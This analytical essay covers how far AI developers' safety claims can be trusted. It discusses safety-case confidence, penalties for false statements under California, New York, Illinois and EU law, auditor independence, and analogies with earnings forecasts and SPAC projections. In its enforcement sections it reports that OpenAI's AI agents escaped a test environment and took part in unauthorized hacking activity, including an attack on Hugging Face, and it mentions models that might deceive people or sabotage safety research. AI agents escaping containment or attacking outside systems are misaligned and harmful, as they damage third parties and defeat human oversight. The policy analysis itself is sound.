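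A tie on near-term questions gives a reader no reason to prefer either group's view of long-term risk. Even a clear winner might not have settled which view to prefer. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* leaves open whether people who predict well over five to eight years hold systematically different views on existential risk. The Institute will score more of the forecasts as 2030 approaches. But most forecasts of existential catastrophe by 2030 were very low, so if no catastrophe occurs, almost everyone will score well and the results will hardly distinguish between them.

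### How much confidence a safety case deserves

A safety case is meant to supply the argument that links a system's capabilities to the harm it could cause. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a case for the claim that deploying a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That claim rests on two narrower ones, each of which needs its own arguments and evidence. The first is that the system wouldn't help attackers with conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. The second is that it poses no risk of new types of attack.

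A decision-maker also needs to know how likely the argument is to be sound. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecaster who predicts a sunny day. If such forecasts have been right 19 times out of 20, a listener can be 95 percent confident in the next one. That 95 percent measures the forecaster's reliability, which is separate from any probability given in the forecast itself.

For a safety case, an assessor can estimate the probability that each part of the argument is correct and then combine the estimates. If every part has to be correct and the parts are independent, the assessor multiplies the probabilities. A simpler method adds up the doubts. Barrett and colleagues tried both on a fragment with only seven parts and found that 95 percent confidence in the whole required about 99.3 percent confidence in each part:

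0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

If a safety case depends on seven independent parts all being true, 95 percent confidence in each gives only about 70 percent confidence in the whole. Reaching 95 percent overall would require about 99.3 percent confidence in each part. A full safety case has many more than seven parts, and some concern future events, for which that much confidence would be hard to justify. Supporting the same claim with several independent arguments would help, because the claim could survive if one of them failed.

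The remaining doubt can matter more than the risk that the developer reports. Suppose a safety case puts the yearly risk of a disaster at 0.1 percent, and the argument has a 95 percent chance of being sound. If it is unsound, suppose the risk is 10 percent. The overall risk is then

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10% ≈ 0.6 percent

A developer that published only the 0.1 percent figure would understate the risk sixfold, even though its argument contained no error. Barrett and colleagues point out that a developer can choose between a strong claim, such as "no cyber risk", and a weaker one that puts a limit on the probability of a given amount of harm. The weaker claim sounds less reassuring but is easier to support. A disclosure duty could require developers to state how confident they are in their conclusion, which would at least show how uncertain the strong claims are.

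The confidence figures are hard to check. Carmakers and aircraft manufacturers have engineering standards that specify how much safety work a given level of risk requires, but frontier developers have to decide this for themselves. In the Delphi method, a panel of experts makes estimates, and Barrett and colleagues experimented with a version that uses language models as the experts. Other people can repeat the procedure and inspect the reasoning, which is an advantage over asking a few employees for their opinion, but a panel can give the same wrong answer every time.

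They also want outsiders to search for "defeaters" (reasons why part of the argument might fail), because developers have blind spots about their own systems. Developers would first address the doubts that are most likely to be right, most damaging to the argument, and easiest to resolve.

This search could also produce a record that regulators can score. A developer that claims 99.3 percent confidence in each of 60 independent parts should expect fewer than one to fail. The chance of three or more failures at that confidence is less than 1 percent, so if outside challengers overturned three parts, bad luck would be an unlikely explanation.

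## Who catches a false claim and what it costs the developer

Outside challengers who overturn three parts of a safety case can show that the developer was too confident, but they can't punish it. A penalty for false statements can punish the developer even if no incident happens. In the inequality for when an optimistic claim is profitable, the expected penalty is d·F, where d is the chance that somebody exposes the claim and F is the penalty if they do. The three American states with frontier AI laws have set F so low that the chance of exposure hardly matters. The European Union's fines can be large enough to change a developer's decision if regulators have a good chance of discovering that a claim was false.

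### What the laws forbid

*California SB 53* (2025), archived by AGORA, bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large frontier developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The word "misleading" extends the law beyond false statements. A developer that ran ten tests, failed one and described only the nine passes could mislead its readers without writing anything false. The first ban doesn't cover claims about lesser harms, such as harassment.

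The bans don't apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that sincerely believed its model was harmless after an afternoon of testing would meet the first condition but probably fail the second. This gives honest but overconfident developers a reason to check their evidence. However, the industry has no agreed standard for how much testing a claim needs. A court might well compare the developer with its rivals, and a claim that every company makes on similarly thin evidence would then look reasonable.

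The exception was a late addition. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for California legislators, lists it among the amendments that responded to the bill's opponents. The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Customers who relied on a false claim can't sue under the statute, and neither can rivals that lost sales because of the claim. The penalty also applies only to large developers, so a frontier developer with revenue below $500 million would break the law by lying about catastrophic risk but owe no fine under it.

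New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, has the same bans and the same exception. It caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and the Illinois General Assembly chose the same amounts. Before the amendment, New York's maximums were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Neither state lets private parties sue under its act, and neither will enforce its ban before January 2027.

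Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking its duties under the Act, or for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information when the Commission requests it. The company must have acted intentionally or negligently, so a careless error can be enough. The article covers optimistic answers to the Commission's AI Office but doesn't directly cover press releases.

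| Law | Maximum fine | Who can seek or impose it | Chance of exposure at which one maximum fine cancels a $200 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Attorney General | None is high enough |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney General | None is high enough |
| Illinois, SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney General | None is high enough |
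| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of worldwide turnover | European Commission | One in three, if turnover is $20 billion |

### When a fine outweighs $200 million

The last column uses the earlier example, in which an optimistic claim is worth B = $200 million. It assumes that damages after an incident don't depend on which claim the developer made, so the optimistic claim stops being profitable when d·F reaches $200 million.

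If a developer gains $200 million from one violation of SB 53, it pays at most $1 million, or half a percent of its gain, even if it is certain to be caught. If its chance of being caught is one in ten, its expected fine is at most $100,000. A fine at the original maximum of $10 million would have left it with $190 million.

A developer with a $20 billion turnover could owe the Commission up to $600 million for a false claim. If the claim earns the developer $200 million, that fine deters it when the chance of exposure is above one in three. If the chance is one in ten, the expected fine is $60 million and the claim is still profitable. The Commission can also impose a smaller fine, such as 1 percent of turnover. That would be $200 million, so even certain exposure would only cancel the gain.

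Repeated violations raise the total fine, but the state laws don't explain how to count them. If a developer makes the same claim in a model report, a blog post and testimony to legislators, a court could treat this as one violation or three. California's Attorney General would have to prove 200 violations and obtain the maximum fine for each to reach $200 million. New York's would need to prove 68, because violations after the first carry higher fines. These totals assume that the false claim is certain to be exposed. If the chance of exposure were one in ten, the developer would have to expect fines for 2,000 violations in California, if exposed, before the claim stopped being profitable.

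Penalties under ordinary consumer law might reach $200 million sooner than penalties under a law written for frontier AI. PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation in its suit over ChatGPT. If a court counted every misled customer as a violation, Florida's maximum would reach $200 million with 20,000 customers, and the $2,500 per violation that California is seeking from OpenAI would reach it with 80,000. Both numbers are small for a popular chatbot, so a general law against deceiving customers could cost a developer far more than a frontier AI law. However, a court might refuse to count violations that way or award much less than the maximum.

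An injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it) can cost more than any of these fines. A developer with $20 billion in annual sales takes in about $55 million a day, so an order that halted all sales would cost it more than $200 million in revenue within four days. Courts would be reluctant to go that far over a misleading paragraph, and might more plausibly order a correction or hold back one model until an outsider had checked it. SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines, so a state that wants an injunction has to rely on other laws.

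An order to surrender profits, which California also seeks, is a weak deterrent by itself. If a developer has a one in ten chance of having its false claim exposed and losing the $200 million gain, it can still expect to keep $180 million on average. The court has to take more than the gain to make up for the cases nobody discovers.

State fines are so small that nearly all of the $2 billion penalty needed at a one-in-ten chance of exposure would have to come from damage to the developer's reputation. A good part of it might, since a court's finding that a company lied about catastrophic risk could make customers, investors and governments doubt everything else it says. The state bans on false claims may therefore matter mainly because they give an attorney general a reason to establish publicly whether a claim was false. SB 53 also leaves other legal remedies in place, so people who can't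 sue under it could still try to use the evidence from an attorney general's case in their own suits.

### How a false claim comes to light

Regulators can learn that a claim is false from the developer's documents, an employee, an auditor or an incident. Suppose these have a 5, 10, 15 and 5 percent chance, respectively, of exposing a particular claim. If they are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is

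1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.95 ≈ 31 percent

With a maximum fine of $600 million, the developer expects to pay about $186 million, slightly too little to deter a claim worth $200 million. If a better audit had a 30 percent chance of catching the claim, the overall chance of detection, d, would rise to 43 percent and the expected fine to $259 million. With a maximum fine of $1 million, the same improvement would add only about $120,000 to the expected fine. A state that wants to benefit from better detection therefore needs larger penalties as well.

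The four routes can also work together. A regulator that doesn't know what to ask for may learn little from a subpoena (a legal demand for information), but an employee's tip may help it decide which document to request. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the state's demand to OpenAI as part of a broad inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks. The later dispute over OpenAI's incident count suggests how much such a demand can add to the public record.

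Burnat and Davidson (2026) explain in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* that Europe's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models itself and require a developer to take action. Evaluation is especially useful against an optimistic claim, since the developer's own files may contain nothing that contradicts it. All of this takes technical staff. Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale* reports that California's Attorney General is building up his office's expertise through a programme on AI oversight and accountability.

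Employees often know most about the gap between a company's evidence and its public claims. SB 53 protects employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a breach of the statute to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, as long as they have reasonable cause to believe it happened. Because the statute bans misleading statements, these employees can flag a misleading model report before anyone has been hurt.

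An employee who sues for retaliation has to show that her report contributed to the company's decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. If she wins, a court may order the company to pay her legal fees. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their directors at least once a quarter, but a report that accuses a director must not go to that director.

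These rules lower the risk of speaking up, but they cover a narrow group. An engineer who trains models but doesn't work on safety incidents would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the legislature removed contractors from the bill, which could exclude some outside testers who see a model before its release. SB 53 also offers no reward, and an employee who owns shares in the company might lose a lot of money by showing that its claims were false. Illinois adopted similar protections, but New York's amended act has no whistleblower section.

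Incident reports may cover fewer incidents than their name suggests. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53 require actual harm, such as death, injury or catastrophe. The fourth, deceptive subversion of the developer's controls, counts only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and seems to have done limited damage, so it would count only if it met the fourth definition, which is arguable either way. Many smaller escapes would be strong evidence of whether a developer's assurances are true, but they probably fall outside the reporting duty.

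A developer also can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. AWP's *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken* reports that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, stressed that Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026) reports that by the end of September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity linked to its agents. OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of training and evaluation data, using some 7,000 graphics processors at a cost of more than $500,000 a day.

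Two days of that search cost as much as the largest fine SB 53 allows for one violation. OpenAI was willing to spend the money, which suggests it has much stronger reasons than the fine to find out what happened. But a regulator could hardly afford to repeat the search, and would need OpenAI's data to do it. The number of incidents the public learns about still depends mostly on how hard the company looks and how much it reports.

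### Auditors whom the developer chooses

An independent auditor could examine the evidence behind a claim without waiting for a tip or an accident. Illinois is the first state to require such audits of frontier developers. Latham & Watkins (2026), a law firm, notes that California and New York have no comparable duty. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the section of the Illinois act on frameworks and model reports. That section also bans misleading statements, so in principle the auditor has to consider whether the developer's claims are honest.

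The auditor can see unredacted documents, although the developer may limit note-taking or insist that the auditor read them on its premises. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. These rules prevent the most obvious kinds of bribery, but the developer still chooses the auditor, pays it and decides whether to rehire it. If an audit pays $5 million a year and the auditor hopes to keep the client for another four years, a harsh report puts $20 million in future fees at risk, even though this year's fee is safe.

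*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested what happens when auditors no longer depend on the companies they inspect. Gujarat required certain industrial plants to hire private auditors, who measured the plants' pollution and reported to the state's environmental regulator. Each plant normally chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers left some plants under that system and randomly selected others for a new one.

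In the new system, the plants no longer chose their auditors. The researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians then repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants, so an auditor who invented a reading risked being caught. Later in the experiment, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the usual system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was typically higher. Under the new system, auditors reported more truthfully, and the share of plants they wrongly passed fell significantly. The plants then reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a false report. The researchers chose at random which plants joined the new system, so the results are strong evidence that the reform caused the improvement. They can't show how much each part of the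 reform contributed, because most of the changes were introduced together.

| | Gujarat, usual system | Gujarat, new system | Illinois, from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | The developer |
| What the fee depends on | Agreement with the plant | Fixed, then partly on accuracy | Anything except the result |
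| Who repeats the auditor's work | Nobody, as a routine | Technicians, at a random sample of plants | Nobody is required to |

The Illinois rules resemble Gujarat's usual system more closely than the reformed one. The developer has to post the auditor's report, which may compensate for some of this because other experts can criticize weak work. But the developer may redact the report first. National Law Review says that the state's regulators will get the full version, but the engrossed bill, which predates the signed act, gives them a redacted copy. If the signed act kept that wording, the regulators will find it hard to judge whether the auditor missed something.

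How far the Gujarat result applies to AI depends on what the auditor has to check. A technician can check a chimney reading by measuring again. Nobody can measure the true chance that a model will help somebody build a weapon, so a state couldn't easily pay auditors for getting it right. An auditor can check simpler facts, such as whether the developer ran every promised test, left out a bad result or counted its incidents correctly, and a second team could repeat that work on a random sample of claims. Illinois could adopt this part of the Gujarat system without having to measure catastrophic risk. It could also assign the auditors itself and bill developers for the audits, as it already bills them for the cost of running the act.

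In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to accept embedded evaluators, outside experts who would work within the companies. An evaluator who is present while staff argue over a test result could learn much more than an auditor who reads the final documents once a year, and might also see which tests the staff decided not to run. But if the developer chooses the evaluators and can dismiss them, this voluntary arrangement has the weakness that Gujarat's reform removed. The pledge's value depends largely on who appoints and pays the evaluators, and on whether they can publish a disagreement without the developer's approval. State law would give the pledge some force, since a large developer that misdescribed its evaluators' findings about catastrophic risk could break the ban on misleading statements.

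### Penalties that need the developer's own evidence

Burnat and Davidson use a mathematical model to study a developer that partly controls the evidence against it. The developer first decides how easy its system will be to audit, t, and how far to reduce the chance of harm, e. A business customer sees both choices. It buys the system if t reaches a required minimum, then decides how closely to monitor it, m. The chance of harm is θ without any precautions and θ − e with them. Usable evidence appears with probability

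p = 1 − exp(−αt − βm)

where α and β show how much auditability and monitoring help. The developer's expected penalty is

penalty scale × (θ − e) × (p + Δ)

where Δ is the extra exposure that comes from independent audits.

A customer that can't afford to switch suppliers has less reason to monitor, because it can do little with what it finds. The developer anticipates this, so it meets the minimum level of auditability to win the sale but goes no further, because more openness costs money and exposes it to penalties. Burnat and Davidson call it "proxy compliance" when a developer satisfies the visible requirement but reduces harm by less than would be best for society.

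In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, the chance of harm starts at 0.6 and the required auditability is 0.2. They set nearly everything else to 1, which makes it best for society to remove the whole risk. If switching is very costly and there are no independent audits, the customer barely monitors (m = 0.03). The chance that evidence appears is then about 0.21, and the developer reduces the risk by only 0.23, leaving a 0.37 chance of harm. The first three rows of the table are their cases, which include no liability. The other three rows show the results of their equations with a liability strength of 0.3.

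| Case | Reduction in the chance of harm | Remaining chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Costly switching, no independent audits | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Easier switching, no independent audits | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Easier switching, strong independent audits | 0.60 | 0 |
| As in the first row, but with zero auditability | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| As in the first row, plus liability for harm | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Zero auditability, plus liability for harm | 0.35 | 0.25 |

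When auditability falls from 0.2 to zero, the penalty leads the developer to reduce the risk by 0.09 instead of 0.23. The remaining reduction comes from the customer's monitoring. Liability adds about 0.26 to the reduction at either level of auditability because, in the model, the developer pays whenever harm occurs, whether or not the developer left useful records. This is slightly less than liability's strength of 0.3 because the customer monitors less as the system becomes safer.

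Strong independent audits do even better in this example, removing the whole risk. Burnat and Davidson consider audit rights the strongest single measure in the model, but they warn that an audit can become a formality if both sides mainly want to look rigorous. Such an audit adds little to Δ. The Gujarat experiment supports this warning, because auditors who depended on the plants often produced reports that were useless as evidence.

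The model doesn't show that liability makes safety claims more accurate. Everyone in it knows the initial risk, θ, so nobody can mislead anyone about it, but an optimistic claim benefits a developer only when readers know less than the developer does. The model also assumes that a court can trace harm to the system that caused it. Burnat and Davidson describe their liability rule as a stylized benchmark and note that even Europe's new product liability law requires proof of a defect and of causation. A developer that keeps few logs could make these harder to prove, which would weaken both liability and the penalty. Their numbers illustrate the argument and don't estimate the effect of any real law.

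The result about evidence applies more directly to safety claims. A developer that has made an optimistic claim has another reason to stay at the minimum level of auditability, because records that would help an auditor find a fault might also show that the claim was misleading. A larger fine could encourage the developer to keep fewer records, unless someone outside the company decides which records it must keep and who can see them.

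### Enforcement up to December 2026

No incident prompted the first public test of SB 53's rules. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it classified as a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework required safeguards for such models to prevent behaviour such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without them. If the accusation was right, OpenAI had broken its own framework, which SB 53 requires it to follow.

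In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that its framework required the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous but said the model's safety report had clarified it. It also said the model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy in its proxy tests and that internal experts agreed.

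The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked this ability, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI admitted it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had sponsored SB 53, thought the framework's meaning was clear.

The ambiguity might help OpenAI under the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. But OpenAI wrote the framework, and it clarified the wording only when it released a model that the disputed requirement might cover. If a court accepted the defence, other companies would learn that vague commitments are safer than exact ones. If the court rejected it, they would have a reason to clarify ambiguous commitments before release. Nolan reports that the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an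 investigation, and the office doesn't appear to have announced any action over the model since.

The dispute shows that outsiders can catch a possible breach by comparing a company's promises with its model report, as the Midas Project did without a subpoena or an accident. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the potential breach embarrassing because SB 53 demands so little, letting a company choose its own safety plan and change it as long as it is honest about following it.

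State officials responded much more visibly after the attack on Hugging Face. In an August 4 letter, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) faulted OpenAI for failing to confirm that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated. California subpoenaed OpenAI, though Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* noted that this didn't mean investigators had found a violation. OpenAI told CBS News (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*) that it looked forward to providing the information and had already strengthened its safeguards, notified affected organizations and published its findings.

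The Associated Press account of the lawsuit that followed in November mentions no claim under SB 53, so California seems to have relied on older laws. That would be a sensible choice, given what the state can collect under SB 53, but it leaves the new law's ban on false statements largely untested. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm they attribute to ChatGPT.

According to Infobae, an official confirmed to Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices in the United States, was also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories. Investigating several companies could let the agency compare how each one tests its models and what it tells the public. That would help it spot a claim that goes well beyond the evidence and learn whether the whole industry makes the same claim on equally weak evidence.

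The EU's AI Office has been able to rely on Article 101 fines only since August 2026, and the Commission doesn't appear to have imposed one on a frontier developer by December. That isn't surprising after four months, but it leaves developers with no case from which to judge how likely a fine is or how close it would come to 3 percent of turnover.

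## What company earnings forecasts show about the two rules

Company earnings forecasts are probably the closest comparison for AI developers' safety claims. A manager who forecasts next year's profit knows more about the company than readers do, writes the forecast without outside help, and often gains from a high number through a better share price or cheaper funding. No regulator seems to have fined a frontier developer for an optimistic claim yet, but American investors have sued listed companies over optimistic forecasts for decades. Researchers have studied what managers predict about their own companies under different rules, and whether the predictions come true.

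Earnings forecasts are a better comparison for disclosure duties than for incident liability. In an American securities class action, shareholders argue that a misleading statement made them pay too much for their shares. They usually sue after the price falls, so a suit usually depends on something like an incident, but they must also show that the statement was misleading. Under incident liability, a developer can owe damages even if everything it said was accurate. Securities suits therefore resemble a penalty for false statements that people enforce mainly after something has gone wrong.

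| Setting | Must the company forecast? | Threat of a lawsuit over a forecast | What the research measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed companies in Japan | In effect, yes | Low | Accuracy |
| Listed American companies after a 1995 reform | No | Lower than before | Number of forecasts |
| American companies that shareholders have just sued | No | Fresh in managers' minds | Amount and precision of disclosure |
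| American companies that joined the stock market by merging with a listed shell, before July 2024 | No | Lower than in an ordinary share offering | Accuracy |

### Required forecasts in Japan

Japan comes closest to a disclosure duty for forecasts. When listed companies announce their yearly results, the stock exchange presses them to also forecast the next year's sales and profits, and almost all do. Lawsuits are much rarer than in the United States. Kato, Skinner and Kunimura (2009), in *Management Forecasts in Japan*, describe these forecasts as "effectively mandated", although managers have considerable freedom over the numbers.

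Kato and colleagues found that the first forecast of the year was systematically too high. Managers then lowered their forecasts during the year, so most companies matched or beat the latest one. Suppose a company forecasts a profit of ¥10 billion in May, cuts the forecast to ¥8.5 billion in February, and reports ¥8.6 billion. It beats its latest forecast by ¥100 million, but its first forecast was about 16 percent too high.

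Forecasts were more optimistic at smaller companies, poor performers and companies with more insider ownership. They were also more optimistic at companies whose earlier forecasts had been too high, even though investors could see those misses. Kato and colleagues conclude that concern for reputation isn't enough to make managers forecast accurately. Investors noticed some of the difference, since forecasts carried more information when investors had reason to believe them.

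Hah, Kim and Cho (2011), in *Optimistic bias in management forecasts by Japanese firms to avoid forecasting losses*, attribute 61.6 percent of the overall bias to the 5.25 percent of companies that avoided forecasting a loss, partly because of their main banks' attitude. If the other companies shared the rest of the bias equally, each loss-avoiding company contributed about 29 times as much as each of the others. This weakens the idea that Japanese managers are simply optimistic by temperament, and suggests that forecasts are least reliable just above a threshold that companies badly want to clear. The thresholds in AI developers' frameworks could also bias their claims, because a model just above "Critical" brings far more trouble than one just below it.

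Japan's forecasts can't show whether the duty itself made them more or less optimistic, because nearly every listed company is subject to it. In a voluntary system, a struggling company could keep quiet. A duty makes it publish a forecast, which may be more optimistic than the forecasts other companies would publish voluntarily. The average optimistic bias could then rise even though investors know more than before.

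Still, Japanese companies publish forecasts every year, and everyone can compare them with the results within months. A single miss doesn't prove that a manager misled anyone, and it does the manager little harm. The forecasts remain optimistic under those conditions, so a duty to publish AI risk forecasts, with no consequence for getting them wrong, would probably leave much of the optimism in developers' safety claims.

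The revisions also affect how such forecasts should be scored. Under the EU Code, a developer might predict that it will reach its next cyber tier in December 2027, move the date to June in its next framework, and reach the tier in June. Its latest forecast would look accurate, even though regulators had planned around the wrong date for months. The AI Office should score both the first forecast and the last.

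### When Congress protected forecasts from lawsuits

American companies don't have to forecast their profits, and in the early 1990s many chose not to because they feared lawsuits, according to *Forward-Looking Statements are Given Safe-Harbor By Congress* (1996), a note by the law firm Wiggin and Dana. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a "safe harbor" that protects listed companies from private suits over many projections and plans. A forecast qualifies if the company attaches meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without the warnings, a plaintiff must prove that whoever made the forecast actually knew it was false.

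*The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001) studied 523 makers of computer hardware, software and drugs. After the Act, significantly more of these companies forecast their earnings or sales, and the average number of forecasts per company rose. An earlier version of the study covered 547 companies and 1,178 forecasts from 1994 and 1996, the years before and after the Act, according to a press release on Newswise. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, had reported that the Act had little effect on disclosure.

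Other changes between 1994 and 1996 could explain some of the increase. Technology shares were rising, and managers with good news have more reason to share it. The Act also made weak lawsuits harder to bring through provisions unrelated to forecasts. Pritchard, Johnson and Nelson (2007), in *Do the Merits Matter More?*, found that a company's accounting measures helped explain the outcomes of suits after the Act but not before it, and they think the Act discouraged frivolous suits. Managers may have been responding to a lower risk of such suits as much as to the safe harbor.

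A later study, *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure*, deals better with the first problem by using state laws that made derivative suits harder to bring. In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, usually against its own directors, and these laws require the shareholder to ask the board to act first. After the laws took effect, companies issued more earnings forecasts and voluntary announcements, and wrote longer discussions of their results. States adopted the laws at different times, so a national boom is a less likely explanation. The increase came mainly from companies with a higher risk of such suits, as one would expect if fear of litigation had been discouraging disclosure.

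The evidence that weaker liability leads companies to say more is therefore fairly good. Whether their forecasts become more or less accurate depends on which companies start to publish them. Suppose four out of ten companies publish forecasts, which are 5 percent too high on average, and a new safe harbor persuades the other six to do the same. If those six had kept quiet only because they feared being sued over honest mistakes, their forecasts might have no bias, and the average for all ten would fall to 2 percent. If they had kept quiet because they couldn't defend their numbers, their forecasts might be 15 percent too high, and the average would rise to 11 percent. The number of forecasts would rise from four to ten in both cases, so a researcher couldn't tell them apart by counting forecasts.

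### What companies say after a lawsuit

If lawsuits make companies more careful, what they publish after being sued should show it. Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009), in *Shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior*, examined companies involved in 827 disclosure-related class actions filed between 1996 and 2005. They found that the companies consistently disclosed less after the suits, even though the safe harbor was in force throughout. They found no evidence that the quality of the disclosures improved.

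In a published reply, *Discussion of 'shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior'*, Lowry (2009) accepts that the amount and precision of disclosure fell but questions how much anyone can learn from this. An earnings forecast of $1.10 a share, for example, is more precise than one of "between $1.00 and $1.20". Rogers and Van Buskirk's explanation for the fall is that managers who have been through a lawsuit think disclosure makes another one more likely.

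Another plausible explanation is that the trouble that leads to a lawsuit can also make a company's future harder to predict. Shareholders tend to sue after bad news and a sharp fall in the share price. A careful manager might then give fewer forecasts, with wider ranges, even if nobody had sued. The results also leave out companies that avoided a lawsuit by being candid. If the threat of litigation mainly affects such companies, a study of companies that got sued will miss most of its benefit.

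Some evidence suggests that optimistic language makes a lawsuit more likely. The D&O Diary's *Use of Optimistic Language in Public Disclosure Statements* (2012) reports on a study by Rogers, Van Buskirk and Sarah Zechman, which found that companies facing securities suits had generally used more optimistic language than companies that weren't sued. In the inequality for when an optimistic claim pays, this would give the optimistic version higher expected legal costs than the candid one. But the companies that sounded most confident may have been sued because their results fell further short of what they had led investors to expect. The study suggests that a company could reduce its legal risk by managing its tone, which an AI developer could do by deleting "robust" from a model report without running another test.

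Companies can also protect themselves by adding warnings. In 2005 the SEC extended the duty to describe business risks so that it covered annual and quarterly reports. Its chair, Paul Atkins, recalls that regulators expected two or three pages, according to Mondaq's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026). The section is now one of the longest in many annual reports. Atkins blames lawyers who list every general hazard, from wars to natural disasters, so that nobody can later accuse the company of failing to warn. He is campaigning for shorter disclosures, so he has reason to stress the problem, but companies do have an incentive to add warnings, because each one costs almost nothing and may defeat a lawsuit.

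Such a document mentions every danger, so it isn't optimistic in the ordinary sense, but readers can't tell from it which dangers the company is worried about. A report on an AI model could have the same problem if it gave pandemics, cyberattacks and rude replies a paragraph each, with no probabilities. A law that requires developers to disclose risks and makes them liable for the ones they leave out would encourage reports like this, unless it also required them to rank or quantify the risks.

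### Four-year forecasts in SPAC mergers

Mergers with special purpose acquisition companies (SPACs) show what companies forecast when they have a lot to gain and relatively little fear of being sued. A SPAC is a listed shell company that holds investors' money and looks for a private company to merge with. The merger puts the private company on the stock market without an initial public offering (IPO), the usual way to start selling shares to the public. The 1995 safe harbor excludes IPOs, so companies that use them rarely publish forecasts, but SPACs and their lawyers generally treated mergers as covered by it.

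Both sides of a SPAC merger benefit from high forecasts. According to the SEC's *Special Purpose Acquisition Companies, Shell Companies, and Projections* (2024), the sponsor who sets up the SPAC usually receives about 20 percent of its shares, which generally have value only if a merger goes through. The sponsor often has just two years to complete one. *Should SPAC Forecasts be Sacked?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021) points out that the private company can use a bold forecast to negotiate a higher price. These companies also tend to be young, so investors have little past performance to go on. A frontier developer about to release a new kind of model is in a similar position.

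*A Hard Look at SPAC Projections* (Blankespoor, Hendricks and colleagues, 2022) covers the forecasts from SPAC mergers between 2004 and 2021. Eighty percent of the mergers came with at least one forecast, and the average forecast looked nearly four years ahead. Companies met only 35 percent of the revenue forecasts that were old enough to check, and they did worse on longer-term ones.

A 35 percent success rate could occur without bias, because if a few companies succeed spectacularly and most disappoint, an honest forecast of average revenue will be too high for most of them. Blankespoor and colleagues therefore also compared the forecasts with what other young companies had achieved. The SPAC companies predicted average revenue growth of 116 percent a year, whereas recent IPO companies had grown by 41 percent and a matched group of listed companies by 36 percent. Over four years, growth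 of 116 percent a year would make a company almost 22 times as large, compared with about four times at 41 percent. A SPAC company that met the average five-year forecast would have been in the top 3 percent of IPO companies.

Perhaps companies with unusually good prospects chose SPACs because SPACs let them describe those prospects. That would explain some of the gap in predicted growth, but not why so many missed their targets. It also doesn't fit the fact that only 38 percent of them gave any forecast in the year after the merger, and those forecasts looked about seven months ahead on average.

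The safe harbor can't fully explain the long forecasts either. Ordinary listed companies have similar protection, yet they rarely publish forecasts more than a year or two ahead. The SPAC companies stopped making long forecasts once shareholders had approved the deal, when a high forecast was less valuable to them. Weak liability seems to have allowed the optimism, while the merger gave companies a reason for it. Blankespoor and colleagues also cite a review of 22 studies from 11 countries that let IPO companies publish forecasts. Most of the studies found the forecasts optimistic.

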